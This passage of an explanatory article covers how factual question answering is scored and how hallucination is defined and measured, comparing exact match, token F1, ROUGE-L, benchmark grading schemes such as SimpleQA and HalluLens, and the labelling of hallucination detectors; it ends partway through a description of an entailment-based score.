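# Measuring hallucination in factual question answering beyond exact-match scoring

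## What is being measured when a model answers a factual question

Factual question answering is a common way to test a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A tester asks the model a question with a short, checkable answer, such as a name or a date, and compares the response with a stored answer. The test matters because language models sometimes produce false statements in the same fluent, assured prose as true ones. Researchers call such statements hallucinations, but they disagree about what the word covers, which changes the results they publish.

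*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, a benchmark (a fixed set of test questions). One question is which Dutch player scored from open play against Argentina at the 2022 men's World Cup, and the stored answer is Wout Weghorst. Four models might answer "Wout Weghorst" (right), "Virgil van Dijk and Wout Weghorst" (half right), "Virgil van Dijk" (wrong) and "I don't know". Exact match gives 1 to an answer that equals the stored one after simple clean-up of the text and 0 to anything else, so only the first answer scores 1. "Virgil van Dijk" and "I don't know" both score 0, although the first leaves a reader with a false belief and the second leads the reader to look elsewhere.

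A finer scale does not solve the problem. If a half-right answer earns 0.5, a model that is half right every time has the same average score as one that is fully right half the time and wrong the other half. The tester also still has to decide where on the scale to put "I don't know", for example level with a wrong answer or above a half-right one, and that depends on what people will do with the answers.

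### The parts of the test

The test consists of a question, a stored reference answer (usually a few words), the model's answer and a grader. The grader may be a rule for comparing text strings, a model trained to judge whether one text follows from another, a general language model given written instructions, or a person.

A reference answer is good evidence about the truth, but it can be wrong even after careful checking. Wei and colleagues wanted questions with a single answer that would not change over time. Their writers could not ask where Barack and Michelle Obama met, because "Chicago" and "the law firm Sidley & Austin" are both correct, so they had to ask for the city or the company. A second person then answered each question independently, and the researchers kept the question only if the two answers agreed. When a third person answered 1,000 of the finished questions, the researchers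 reviewed the mismatches by hand and estimated that around 3% of the items were faulty. Some questions were ambiguous, and for others reputable sources disagreed. A model close to a perfect score may therefore be losing its last few points to mistakes in the references.

Wei and colleagues gave ChatGPT the reference answer and the model's answer, and had it grade the model's answer as "correct", "incorrect" or "not attempted". These labels separate declining to answer from answering wrongly. But a partly right answer is still graded "incorrect" if any of it contradicts the reference.

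### Answering from memory and answering from documents

In a closed-book test, the model gets only the question and must rely on what it learned in training. In a document-based test, also called open-book, it gets text to read as well. *Time Present and Time Past* (2026), a benchmark built on documents that change over the years, writes the closed-book answer as *a* = *f*(*q*), where *f* is the model and *q* is the question. The answer becomes *a* = *f*(*q*, *D*) when the testers add *D*, the documents from which they built the question, and *a* = *f*(*q*, *C*) when a search step supplies a set *C* of retrieved passages instead. This last arrangement, called retrieval-augmented generation, adds a source of error outside the model, since the search may miss the passage that contains the answer.

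A model that does well on one factuality test may do badly on another. In *The FACTS Leaderboard*, Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models on a set of Google benchmarks. On closed-book questions, OpenAI's o3 was correct 57.1% of the time and Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus 30.6%. On a test where the response had to stay within a supplied document, o3 scored 36.2% and Opus 62.1%. Scores are not comparable across the two tests, because the researchers kept only closed-book questions that five other models had all got wrong, while the document test calls for long responses and has its own graders. But these differences do not easily explain why the two models' order reversed. Opus declined more of the closed-book questions, but o3 was still well ahead on the questions each model attempted, at 58.2% to 35.5%.

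*Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (2026) points out that a correct open-book answer does not show whether the model took it from the document, remembered it from training or guessed. A model that remembers the 2022 match may name Weghorst without using the match report it was given. The tester has to ask the same question without the report to find out whether the model needed it.

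### Two criteria under one word

*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces the term to research on machine translation, where it meant output unrelated to the source sentence. Researchers on summarization then used it for any statement that the source text did not support, even a true one. As models grew more capable, it also came to mean content that is false about the world, though the older uses survived. The paper gives the example of a model that reads a passage placing Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street and, when asked where Holmes lives, replies that he is fictional and has no real address. The reply is true of the world, but it counts as a hallucination when judged against the passage.

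A definition of hallucination that covers both uses is "a false or unsupported statement presented as fact", but most of the difficulty comes from combining false and unsupported statements in one category. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) separate them in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*. Under *factual correctness*, an answer fails if it contradicts the reference or contains a specific false detail, such as a wrong date or name, even if the reference doesn't cover that detail. Under *reference faithfulness*, an answer fails if it contains anything the reference doesn't support.

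The two criteria usually agree. If the reference answer for the capital of France is "Paris", then "Lyon" fails under both, and so does "Paris, founded in 1887", because the date is invented. The criteria disagree only when an answer is correct and adds true information that the short reference lacks. For the football question, such an answer would name Weghorst and correctly add that he scored in the 83rd minute and again in stoppage time.

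| Response (reference: "Wout Weghorst") | Exact match | SimpleQA grade | Hallucination under factual correctness? | Hallucination under reference faithfulness? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weghorst | 1 | Correct | No | No |
| Weghorst, with the true times of his goals | 0 | Correct | No | **Yes** |
| Van Dijk and Weghorst | 0 | Incorrect | Yes | Yes |
| Van Dijk | 0 | Incorrect | Yes | Yes |
| "I don't know" | 0 | Not attempted | No | No |

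The case in the second row is common. Reference answers are a few words long, and *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), a revised version of the benchmark, notes that current systems often give longer, more elaborate answers even to narrow questions. A grader that follows the stricter criterion will then penalize models for saying more than the reference does. Valjakka and colleagues found that graders with such instructions erred mostly by flagging answers that people judged correct.

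Reference faithfulness is still a reasonable criterion for some tasks. When a model summarizes a contract, the reader does not want statements from outside the contract, even true ones. Testers misuse the criterion when they apply it to a two-word reference and report the result as a rate of falsehood.

### HalluLens and the training-data standard

In *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) measure hallucination against the information the model had access to. They call a response an *intrinsic* hallucination if it is inconsistent with the text in the prompt, and an *extrinsic* hallucination if it is inconsistent with the model's training data and the prompt can neither support nor refute it. They treat the truth of a response as a separate property, factuality, so a model that repeats an error from its training data has made a factual mistake but has not hallucinated.

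Bang and colleagues' reasons for measuring hallucination separately from factual accuracy are partly practical. Training a model to decline when it is unsure reduces hallucination without adding knowledge, whereas supplying new documents can correct outdated facts, so one combined score would hide which remedy worked. They add that the truth changes over time and people dispute it, while a model's training data stays fixed. Outsiders can seldom inspect that data, so they assume that the training data of most advanced models includes Wikipedia and draw their questions from it.

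HalluLens has three new tasks for extrinsic hallucination. PreciseWikiQA consists of 5,000 short questions, which a language model generates afresh from Wikipedia pages so that the test cannot leak into later training data. LongWiki requires answers of a paragraph or more, whose individual claims are checked against Wikipedia. NonExistentRefusal consists of questions about invented things, such as an animal named "Penapis lusitanica", so any description of them is a hallucination.

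On PreciseWikiQA, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B declined 56.8% of the questions and was wrong on 26.8% of those it answered. OpenAI's GPT-4o declined only 4.1% and was wrong on 45.2% of those it answered. GPT-4o answered 52.6% of all questions correctly, compared with 31.6% for Llama. When asked about invented things, GPT-4o treated them as real in 42.3% of cases and Llama in 6.9%. Counting only correct answers would have shown that GPT-4o recalled more, but not that Llama gave false answers less often.

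PreciseWikiQA works much like SimpleQA. In both, a language model grades responses to short questions against stored answers. They differ in how questions are chosen and how refusals are treated. Bang and colleagues count a refusal in PreciseWikiQA as a fault because the model should have learned the answer. The survey *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025) takes the training-data standard further and counts even a true statement as a hallucination if nothing in the training data supports it. A score based on either definition does not measure how often users will receive false answers.

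### Abstention, confidence, grounding and fine-tuning

An *abstention* is a response that declines to answer, such as "I don't know" or a suggestion to look the matter up. It makes no false claim, though it may be unhelpful. Exact-match scoring gives it a zero, the same as an error.

*Confidence* has two senses. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, call a response confident if it does not explicitly express uncertainty. Other researchers mean a number, such as the percentage a model states when asked how sure it is, or how often it repeats an answer over many tries. In the first sense, a hedged mistake such as "I'm not sure, but maybe van Dijk" is not confident, so Kim and colleagues do not count it as a hallucination, while under the SimpleQA rules it is incorrect. Most of the literature is vague on this point. Of the papers with "hallucination" in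 the title that Kim and colleagues audited at five major conferences, only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error.

*Grounding* is the support an answer has in the documents the model was given or cites. A grounded answer can be false if the document is wrong, and a model can correctly state a fact it learned in training that the documents don't contain.

*Fine-tuning* is further training of an existing model on a chosen set of examples or rewards. It follows pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text. Pretraining alone leaves errors. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) show in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that, in a simplified setting, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong if 20% of birthdays appear exactly once in the training text. Fine-tuning may reduce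 such errors, but it may also just change how often the model abstains or how long its answers are. Any of these changes can move a single score.

### What an evaluator has to settle first

An evaluator needs to know which criterion applies before looking at any score. For a general question-answering service, it is presumably factual correctness. For an assistant that must keep to a company's own documents, it is grounding, and a true fact from elsewhere counts as a fault. Valjakka and colleagues recommend that benchmark papers state the criterion explicitly and that the grader's instructions match it. Otherwise, nobody can interpret a claim that some technique "reduces hallucinations by 40%", which is the kind of claim Liu and colleagues question.

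Some errors also do more harm than others. Kalai and colleagues observe that a made-up expansion of an acronym does less harm than a made-up capacity limit for an elevator, and that overestimating the elevator's limit is worse than a small slip in a student's study notes. Which of two models is better can depend on how much worse an error is than an abstention. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA. The older one, o4-mini, was slightly more accurate, with 24% of its answers correct against 22% for gpt-5-thinking-mini. But o4-mini was wrong on 75% of the questions and abstained on 1%, while the newer model was wrong on 26% and abstained on 52%. If a wrong answer is appreciably worse than an abstention, the newer model is clearly preferable.

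Finally, the choice of score depends on the decision it will inform. The closed-book benchmark AA-Omniscience (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) yields several scores, and in one 2026 ranking by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, a different model led on each. GPT-6 Astra had the best net score, which subtracts wrong answers from correct ones. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 67%. MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest hallucination rate, at 1%. That rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not answer correctly, so a model that knows very little can still reach 1% by declining almost everything it does not know. A low rate alone is therefore a poor reason to choose MiniCPM5-1B for a help desk. For deciding whether a round of fine-tuning made a model more reliable, the ranking is less useful than counts of how often the model was correct,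 was wrong or declined to answer on the same questions before and after the training.

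## What exact match and word overlap miss

Counts of correct, wrong and declined answers are only as accurate as the rule used to classify them. The simplest rules compare strings of text. Many evaluations still use the string-comparison rules from *SQuAD* (2016), the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, in which a system answers questions about a Wikipedia passage.

### Four string rules

Exact match works as follows:

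1. Convert the model's answer and every reference answer to lower case.
2. Delete punctuation.
3. Delete the articles "a", "an" and "the", and reduce repeated spaces to one.
4. Compare the cleaned answer with each cleaned reference. The score is 1 if it is identical to any of them and 0 otherwise.

*Token F1* gives partial credit for shared words. A token here is a word that remains after the clean-up. Precision (*P*) is the number of tokens the answer shares with the reference, divided by the number of tokens in the answer. Recall (*R*) is the same number of shared tokens divided by the number in the reference. The score combines the two:

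F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

If the texts share no tokens, F1 is 0. If there are several references, the scorer normally keeps the highest F1.

The "contains" rule marks an answer correct if the reference appears anywhere in it, which suits models that reply in full sentences. But a plain substring search can accept wrong answers. For example, "Romania" would pass when the reference is "Oman". *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting* (2026) therefore requires the reference to appear as a complete word or phrase.

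*ROUGE-L*, which comes from summarization research, takes word order into account. It replaces the number of shared tokens with the length of the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, though not necessarily side by side. *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation* (2023) gives the example of a reference, "8 September 2010", and an answer containing "September 8, 2010". For the two dates alone, exact match gives 0, the "contains" rule fails the answer, token F1 gives 1 and ROUGE-L gives 0.67.

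### One question, seven answers

The logician Kurt Gödel was born in 1906 in Brno, a city then in Austria-Hungary and called Brünn in German. Suppose the question is where he was born, and the only reference answer is "Brno".

| Answer | Is it true? | Exact match | Token F1 | Contains "Brno"? | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brno | Yes | 1 | 1 | Yes | 1 |
| Brünn | Yes | 0 | 0 | No | 0 |
| Brno, Austria-Hungary | Yes | 0 | 0.67 | Yes | 0.67 |
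| Brno, in 1908 | Right city, false year | 0 | 0.5 | Yes | 0.5 |
| not Brno | No | 0 | 0.67 | Yes | 0.67 |
| Vienna | No | 0 | 0 | No | 0 |
| I don't know | Makes no claim | 0 | 0 | No | 0 |

The clean-up turns "Brno, Austria-Hungary" into two tokens, "brno" and "austriahungary". Only "brno" is in the reference, so *P* is 0.5, *R* is 1 and F1 is 0.67. "Not Brno" gets the same scores, so a correct answer with an added true detail scores the same as a denial of the correct answer. ROUGE-L equals token F1 throughout because a one-word reference has no word order to compare.

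Exact match gives six of the seven answers a zero, including a correct name for the city, a wrong city and an admission of ignorance. The "contains" rule correctly accepts "Brno, Austria-Hungary", but it also accepts the false year and the denial. Tran (2026) acknowledges this weakness in *Not One Belief* with the answer "Norman Rockwell, not Edward Hopper", which is accepted when the reference is Edward Hopper. Adding "Brünn" to the reference answers would fix one row of the table, but no list of reference answers would make any of these rules distinguish "Vienna" from "I don't know". A tester who cares about that difference has to identify abstentions separately.

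The scores also depend on details of the script. *Instruction-Following Evaluation of Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) replaces hyphens with spaces, which would make "Brno, Austria-Hungary" three tokens and lower its F1 to 0.5. *Rank4Gen* (2026) averages over the references, whereas SQuAD takes the maximum. If both "Brno" and "Brünn" were references, the answer "Brno" would get 0.5 for exact match, so a more complete reference list would have lowered the score. *IndoNutriQA* (2026), a set of Indonesian questions about clinical nutrition, found that the standard clean-up, which deletes articles, reduces "vitamin A" to "vitamin", so exact match treats the two as the same answer. Of its 911 references, 67 contain a standalone "a".

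### How large the error is

People often fail exact match too. When the SQuAD researchers scored one person's answers against other people's, that person got 77.0% on exact match and 86.8% on F1. Most mismatches came from optional words, as when one person answered "monsoon trough" and another "movement of the monsoon trough".

The gap was much larger for the first general-purpose language models, which tended to answer in sentences. Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models*, regraded 1,490 distinct answers that twelve systems had given to 301 questions from NQ-Open, a benchmark built from real Google searches. Two of the researchers judged each answer using a search engine, without knowing which system it came from, and a third person settled the 202 disagreements.

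OpenAI's InstructGPT scored 12.6% under exact match and 71.4% under human grading. Adding 64 sample questions and answers to its prompt raised its exact-match score by 21 points, to 33.9%, but its human-graded score by only 4, to 75.8%. This suggests that the samples mostly taught the model how to phrase its answers. EMDR², the best system under exact match, scored 53.2% by that measure and 73.1% under human grading, where InstructGPT with the samples ranked first. Across all 12 systems, scores averaged 24 points higher under human grading than under exact match. The exact-match ranking had a correlation of only 0.23 with the human ranking, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The token F1 ranking was only slightly closer to the human one, with a correlation of 0.37.

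Kamalloo and colleagues also sorted the 493 correct answers that exact match had missed. About half expressed a reference answer in different words. Another 20.6% answered questions for which the references listed only some of many possible answers, and 15.0% were more or less specific than the reference, such as "1960" for "July 4, 1960". The remaining 14% or so came from ambiguous questions and wrong references. One reference gave "K'iche" as the largest ethnic group in Mexico, so the correct answer, "Mestizos", scored zero, and a better way of comparing strings would not have fixed that.

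Current models come much closer to the references when they have a tuned prompt and a fixed output format, but exact match can still rank them in the wrong order. *SAGE-QA* (Sekharan, Umapathy and Phadke, 2026) tested two models on 10,000 questions from SQuAD 2.0, a later version of the dataset that adds questions the passage does not answer. About half of the 10,000 were of this kind, and the model should abstain on them. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 86.66% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 85.21%. On the answerable questions, Claude gave 888 answers that matched no reference. A third model, gpt-6-luna, graded these answers in two ways, rating 95.3% as complete and supported by the passage but only 35.5% as equivalent to a reference.

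These two figures differ because the equivalence instructions penalized any meaningful omission or addition, even a true one, which is close to the reference-faithfulness criterion. When the researchers gave credit for equivalence, Claude moved ahead of Gemini, 92.81 to 91.67. No person checked the grader's decisions, so the 95.3% is a rough estimate, but it suggests that most of these 888 zeros were not hallucinations.

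The same study shows how fine-tuning can complicate an exact-match comparison. Meta's Llama 3 8B, a much smaller model, rose from 56.88% to 90.94% after training on 87,000 SQuAD 2.0 examples, which put it above both Claude and Gemini. Part of this gain was better abstention: the model answered 597 of the unanswerable questions, down from 2,558. But the training examples also exposed the model to the usual length and wording of SQuAD's reference answers. Sekharan and colleagues did not run the additional grading on the fine-tuned models, so the share of the 34-point gain that came from phrasing is unknown.

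The "contains" rule does better where answers are brief. In *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?*, Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues (2026) asked models for capitals, countries and official languages in English, German, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu, and marked an answer correct if it contained the reference in lower case. When they checked 750 responses by hand, the rule was right in over 95% of cases in English and over 88% in the other languages. The conditions were easy because the prompts asked for only a brief answer, which left little room for denials or false details. Even so, an error rate of up to 12% is larger than many of the differences between models that researchers report. Because the rule is less reliable outside English, it could also make a model look worse in Hindi than it is.

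### Numbers and dates

Exact match gives every wrong number a zero, regardless of the size of the error. *Time to Revisit Exact Match* (Abbood, Meng and Collier, 2025) illustrates this with two questions: how many hours before halothane anaesthesia a patient should stop taking levodopa, a Parkinson's drug (correct answer 8), and how many hours apart two American time zones are (correct answer 3). Model A answers 8 and 5, while model B answers 24 and 3. Both score 50%, but A is off by 2 hours on the time-zone question and B is off by 16 hours on the medical one. Token F1 and ROUGE-L don't measure the size of the error either, because an answer written only in digits either matches completely or not at all.

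Abbood and colleagues collected 3,434 questions whose answers are dates or durations and tested six open models. They measured the size of errors with the symmetric mean absolute percentage error, or sMAPE. For a predicted value *p* and a true value *t*, the error is

|*p* − *t*| / (|*p*| + |*t*|)

which they express as a percentage and average over the questions. If the true answer is 54 years, a prediction of 53 has an error of 0.9%. Llama 3.3 70B, asked how many days the Ingenuity helicopter took to reach Mars, answered 0.057 when the expected answer was 418, an error of nearly 100%. That model had the best exact-match score of the six, but Qwen2.5-14B had the lowest average error. Otherwise the two measures ranked the models similarly, so error size is more useful as a supplement to exact match than as a replacement.

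On questions about Wikipedia tables, 49.5% of the wrong answers were off by exactly one, usually one year. Some of these may not be mistakes, since a birth year alone leaves two possible ages.

Percentage error can make large mistakes about calendar years look small. Qwen2.5-7B put the racing driver Jenson Button's first championship in 2018 instead of 2009. By the formula above, the error is only 0.2%, but nine years is a long time in a racing career. Abbood and colleagues therefore also used a measure that scales each error by how widely the true answers vary, which produced quite different rankings. A tester has to decide what counts as a large error for each type of question.

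### What overlap labels do to research on hallucination detectors

String rules also affect research on *hallucination detectors*, which score how doubtful an answer looks without consulting a reference. One common detector is perplexity, which is high when the model gave low probability to the words it produced. Another is semantic entropy, which is high when the model's repeated answers to the same question differ in meaning. To test a detector, researchers need to know which answers are wrong, and many label an answer a hallucination if its ROUGE-L score, a measure of word overlap, falls below some threshold.

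The usual measure of a detector is the *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a lower doubt score than a randomly chosen incorrect one. A detector that guesses at random gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1. The calculation takes the labels of "correct" and "incorrect" as given, so any errors in them affect the result.

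Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Progress*, tested how much this matters. They had two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, answer about 11,600 questions from NQ-Open, SQuAD and TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. They labelled every answer twice, once with a ROUGE-L threshold of 0.3 and once by having GPT-4o mini compare it with the reference. These are the AUROC scores for Mistral on NQ-Open, with no sample answers in the prompt:

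| Detector | With ROUGE-L labels | With language-model labels |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the answer | 0.934 | 0.634 |
| eRank (from the model's internal activations) | 0.925 | 0.678 |
| Eigenscore (from the model's internal activations) | 0.873 | 0.669 |
| Perplexity | 0.852 | 0.584 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.836 | 0.729 |

With ROUGE-L labels, the best detector in the table measures only the length of the answer, and semantic entropy is the worst. Semantic entropy becomes the best when a language model does the labeling. Perplexity's score falls 31% from its original 0.852. The paper gives the fall as 45.9% because it divides the drop by the lower score.

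The ROUGE-L formula explains why length does so well as a detector. If the reference is one word and an answer of *n* words contains it, the score is 2/(*n* + 1), which is below 0.3 when the answer has six or more words. "Kurt Gödel was born in Brno" scores 0.29 and would be labelled a hallucination, while "not Brno" scores 0.67 and would be labelled correct. These labels partly reflect answer length, so a detector that responds to length will predict them well. In the setting shown in the table, ROUGE-L labelled 7.8% of Mistral's answers correct, compared with 39.0% for GPT-4o mini.

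The distortion varied by model and prompt. For Llama on TriviaQA, language-model labels raised the AUROC of perplexity from 0.733 to 0.789. When the prompt included five sample answers, which encouraged short replies, perplexity's average AUROC was nearly the same under both kinds of label for Llama but still differed widely for Mistral.

GPT-4o mini's labels can also be wrong. Janiak and colleagues compared GPT-4o mini and ROUGE-L with human judgments on 200 answers, and GPT-4o mini's labels matched the human judgments far more often. But they chose answers on which the two methods disagreed, so the comparison probably exaggerates how bad ROUGE-L is on ordinary answers.

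Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) explain in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* when wrong labels favour a particular detector. Labelling errors that are unrelated to a detector's scores add noise and may pull every AUROC towards 0.5, but they do not systematically favour any detector. If the errors and the scores both depend on something else, such as answer length, the ranking of detectors becomes biased. For example, one detector multiplies the probabilities of all the words in an answer. Each probability is below 1, so longer answers look more doubtful, and ROUGE-L also tends to mark them as incorrect. The detector then appears to find errors when it is partly measuring length.

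Santilli and colleagues tested answer length as a detector across four datasets and four models. It was competitive with real detectors when the labels came from word overlap, but ranked last when they came from language models. Four people also labelled 450 answers each, and the researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. A prompted language model scored between 0.80 and 0.85 with each person, about as high as the people scored with one another. ROUGE-L scored about 0.46 with a threshold of 0.1, about 0.2 with 0.3 and zero with 0.5, which several published studies had used.

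One form of ROUGE-L did much better, at 0.71 to 0.75. It uses recall alone and requires every word of the reference to appear in the answer in order, which makes it similar to the "contains" rule. It doesn't penalize long answers, but a model can score well by listing several wrong answers alongside the right one.

### When to keep exact match

Exact match still has advantages. It costs almost nothing, gives the same result every time and lets anyone see why an answer passed or failed. A language-model grader can make mistakes and may change when its provider updates it. Tran planned to check the "contains" rule against a language-model grader but kept the rule as the main measure because the grader did not meet the accuracy standard set before the experiment.

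The case for exact match is strongest when the output format is fixed. *ReCoQA* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) contains 29,270 questions about Chinese real estate, with answers that come from database queries and map lookups. Zhang and colleagues kept exact match after comparing it with a language-model grader on four models, where the two methods gave overall scores within about 0.3 percentage points of each other. The individual mistakes they found were made by the grader, which marked correct lists wrong when the items were in a different order and accepted a list of items as the answer to a "how many" question.

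The machine-learning author Sebastian Raschka recommends exact match when the expected answer has one standard form, such as the labels "positive" and "negative". It can also suit short factual answers, if the tester sets the clean-up rules before seeing the model's mistakes. Other structured outputs have better automatic checks: a tolerance for numbers, unit tests for code, and a comparison of fields for structured data.

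If a fact has a few known names, it may be enough to list them or write a pattern that covers them. Kamalloo and colleagues tested this on an older set of 444 questions whose references were text patterns. The patterns ranked the seven systems as people did, except that the two versions of InstructGPT were out of order, but underestimated accuracy by 9.9 points on average. This approach is therefore safer for comparing models than for estimating how often a model is right.

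For free-form answers, exact match works well as a first pass because a match is strong evidence that the answer is correct, barring a bad reference or a clean-up error like the one with "vitamin A". Non-matches are weak evidence either way and need a second look. Sekharan and colleagues used exact match like this. Of Claude's 10,000 responses, 8,521 matched a reference or were correct abstentions, and 165 were abstentions on answerable questions, leaving only 1,314 for a more expensive grader.

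## Grading partial, padded and contradictory answers

A person or a language model grades the answers that exact match could not settle. If the only grades are "right" and "wrong", the grader has to choose between them for an incomplete answer, a correct answer with an invented date, and an answer that contradicts the reference. More grades can distinguish these answers, but each added grade gives graders another boundary to disagree about.

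### SimpleQA's three grades

SimpleQA contains 4,326 questions. About a third of the answers are dates, a quarter are people's names and 15% are numbers. The questions are harder than ordinary ones, because writers could keep a question only if at least one of four responses from OpenAI models was wrong. Wei and colleagues define the grades as follows:

- *Correct*: the answer contains the whole reference answer and does not contradict it.
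- *Incorrect*: the answer contradicts the reference in any way, even with a hedge.
- *Not attempted*: the answer lacks some or all of the reference but does not contradict it.

The grader's instructions also require numbers to be correct to the last significant figure of the reference. If the reference is "120k", then 115k and 124k are correct and 113k is incorrect, while "around 100k" counts as not attempted because it neither confirms nor contradicts the reference. An answer may leave out what the question implies, so "San Francisco" is enough when the reference is "San Francisco, California". It may also add details, such as dates of birth when the question asks only for the names of Barack Obama's daughters.

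Hedging changes the grade only when an answer is incomplete. An answer that names both daughters is correct even if the model says it would have to double check, and a wrong name is incorrect even if it is tentative. "Malia" alone is incorrect, although it contradicts nothing and the definition above would make it "not attempted". If the model adds that it is unsure of the other name, the answer becomes "not attempted". Penalizing a model for presenting half an answer as the whole is sensible, but the count of incorrect answers then mixes false statements with true, incomplete ones.

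*SimpleQA Verified* had this grader mark each response ten times, with a setting that makes its output more random, and examined the responses whose grades varied most. Many of these contained extra information, approximate numbers or a claim that the information did not exist. The revised benchmark therefore includes an acceptable range in each numerical reference answer, allowing no deviation for small counts, about 1% either way for medium-sized quantities and about 5% for very large ones. An answer of 8,333 United Nations volunteers, where the reference is 8,282, went from incorrect to correct. The benchmark's F-score combines a model's accuracy on all questions with its accuracy on those it attempted. On the same 1,073 questions, the new ranges raised the F-score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from 56.5% to 58.4%.

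The revision also changed the grade from "incorrect" to "not attempted" for responses that list several possible answers without choosing one. Changing the grader's instructions can therefore lower a model's error count.

Benchmarks disagree more about how to grade responses that say no information is available. *SimpleQA Verified* treats "I cannot find any information" as not attempted. *KoSimpleQA* (Ko, Chae and colleagues, 2025), a set of 938 questions about Korean culture, counts a response as incorrect if it is vague or claims that no record exists when one does. The *KoSimpleQA* rule seems better for measuring hallucination, at least when a response wrongly claims that no record exists, because that is a false statement about the world and not just a description of the model's own limits, as "I couldn't find it" is.

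Cheng and colleagues keep the three grades but let the grader answer "unknown" when it cannot determine whether a response agrees with the reference. They found that this made its other grades more accurate.

### A grade for nearly right answers

AA-Omniscience has a fourth grade, "partially correct", which Jackson and colleagues define as accurate and nearly complete but not at the correct level of detail. One of its 6,000 questions asks for the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The reference is 24.8, so "25" is partially correct and "28.0" is incorrect. An answer of 25 would be incorrect under SimpleQA's original rule because it doesn't match the reference to the last figure, but it would be correct under the 1% tolerance that *SimpleQA Verified* gives many measurements.

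The new "partially correct" grade is hard to apply consistently. According to the grader's instructions, "100.2 million" is correct when the reference is "100 million", but "28.1 million" is only partially correct when the reference is 28, because it is more detailed than necessary. "1.5" is incorrect when the reference is "1.5.0", a version of the programming library NumPy, even though the answer is only incomplete. That last rule is reasonable because a nearly right version number may refer to different software. A partially correct answer counts as zero in the benchmark's net score, like an abstention, while an incorrect answer lowers the score.

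### Eight classes in order

*How Correct Is Your Answer?* (Yotkova, Kastreva and colleagues, 2026) sorts answers into eight classes, ranked from most to least correct. One of its example questions asks for three cities in Europe, for which the reference answer might be "Paris, Rome and Madrid".

| Class | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | Same as the reference | Paris, Rome and Madrid |
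| Equivalent | Same meaning in other words | The capitals of France, Italy and Spain |
| Alternative-correct | Different, but also right | Vienna, Oslo and Prague |
| Overinclusive-valid | Correct, with a true addition | Paris, Rome and Madrid, all of them capitals |
| Partial | Only part of what the question asks for | Paris and Rome |
| Overinclusive-invalid | Correct, with a false addition | Paris, Rome, Madrid and Cairo |
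| Invalid | Wrong | Cairo, Lima and Tokyo |
| Contradictory | Contradicts the reference or the premise of the question | Europe has no cities |

The top three classes share a rank. Partial answers rank above correct answers with a false addition, so an omission counts as a smaller error than a fabrication. Yotkova and colleagues present the order as a design choice that users can adapt, for example by swapping "partial" and "overinclusive-valid".

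People also sorted the responses of three models to about 1,000 questions each. Gemini 2.0 Flash gave 251 partial answers and GPT-4o gave 37. If invalid, contradictory and overinclusive-invalid answers count as errors, Gemini's error rate is about 22% and GPT-4o's is 14%. Counting partial answers as errors too raises the rates to 47% and 17%. Most of the apparent gap between the two models would then come from partial answers, and a single "incorrect" grade would hide that.

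### True and false additions

A short reference seldom shows whether an added detail is true. If the reference for Gödel's birthplace is "Brno" and the answer is "Brno, in 1908", the grader has to know that he was born in 1906 or look it up. *SimpleQA Verified* avoids the problem by telling the grader to ignore everything beyond the direct answer unless it contradicts the reference. This makes the grades more repeatable, but invented details go unpenalized.

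Two Arabic datasets give opposite labels to a correct answer that contains a false detail. *HalluScore* (Alansari and Luqman, 2026) contains 827 questions that tend to provoke hallucinations. Its annotators label such an answer "no hallucination" and mark the false words separately. In HalluTruthQA, the whole response is labeled a hallucination. *Halluscoring 2026* (Alansari, Bouchekif and colleagues, 2026) combined the two datasets for a competition between hallucination detectors, so the same kind of answer could carry opposite labels in the detectors' training data.

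In short answers, true additions appear to be far more common than false ones. Yotkova and colleagues had people sort the responses of three models, and among the correct answers, 552 had a true addition and 29 had a false one. A grader that flagged every addition as a hallucination would have been wrong on 95% of these answers. The models were instructed to answer concisely, as in an exam, and longer answers would probably contain more false details. In HalluScore, Grok 4 had the highest rate of false details in correct answers among 17 models, probably about 4%. Alansari and Luqman print it as 0.04%, but one answer out of 827 would be 0.12%, so the figure is presumably a proportion, not a percentage.

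### Scoring answers by entailment

To test whether automatic scores follow the order of the eight classes, Yotkova and colleagues built CAP-Correctness, a set of 8,827 answers to questions from three multiple-choice tests. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model, wrote each answer after being given the question, the reference, a class and an instruction, such as to add one short false detail. People relabelled 1,638 of the answers and agreed with the machine-made labels at a kappa of 0.779. Only one person relabelled each of these answers, so it is unclear how well two people would agree.

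Yotkova and colleagues' own score, CAP (Context-Aware Precision), relies on an entailment model, which estimates whether one statement follows from another. It works as follows:

1. A small language model turns the question and the reference into a statement, such as "Gödel was born in Brno", and does the same with the question and the model's answer.
2. The entailment model takes the reference statement as given and estimates the probability that the answer statement follows from it (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). It then does the same in the other direction.
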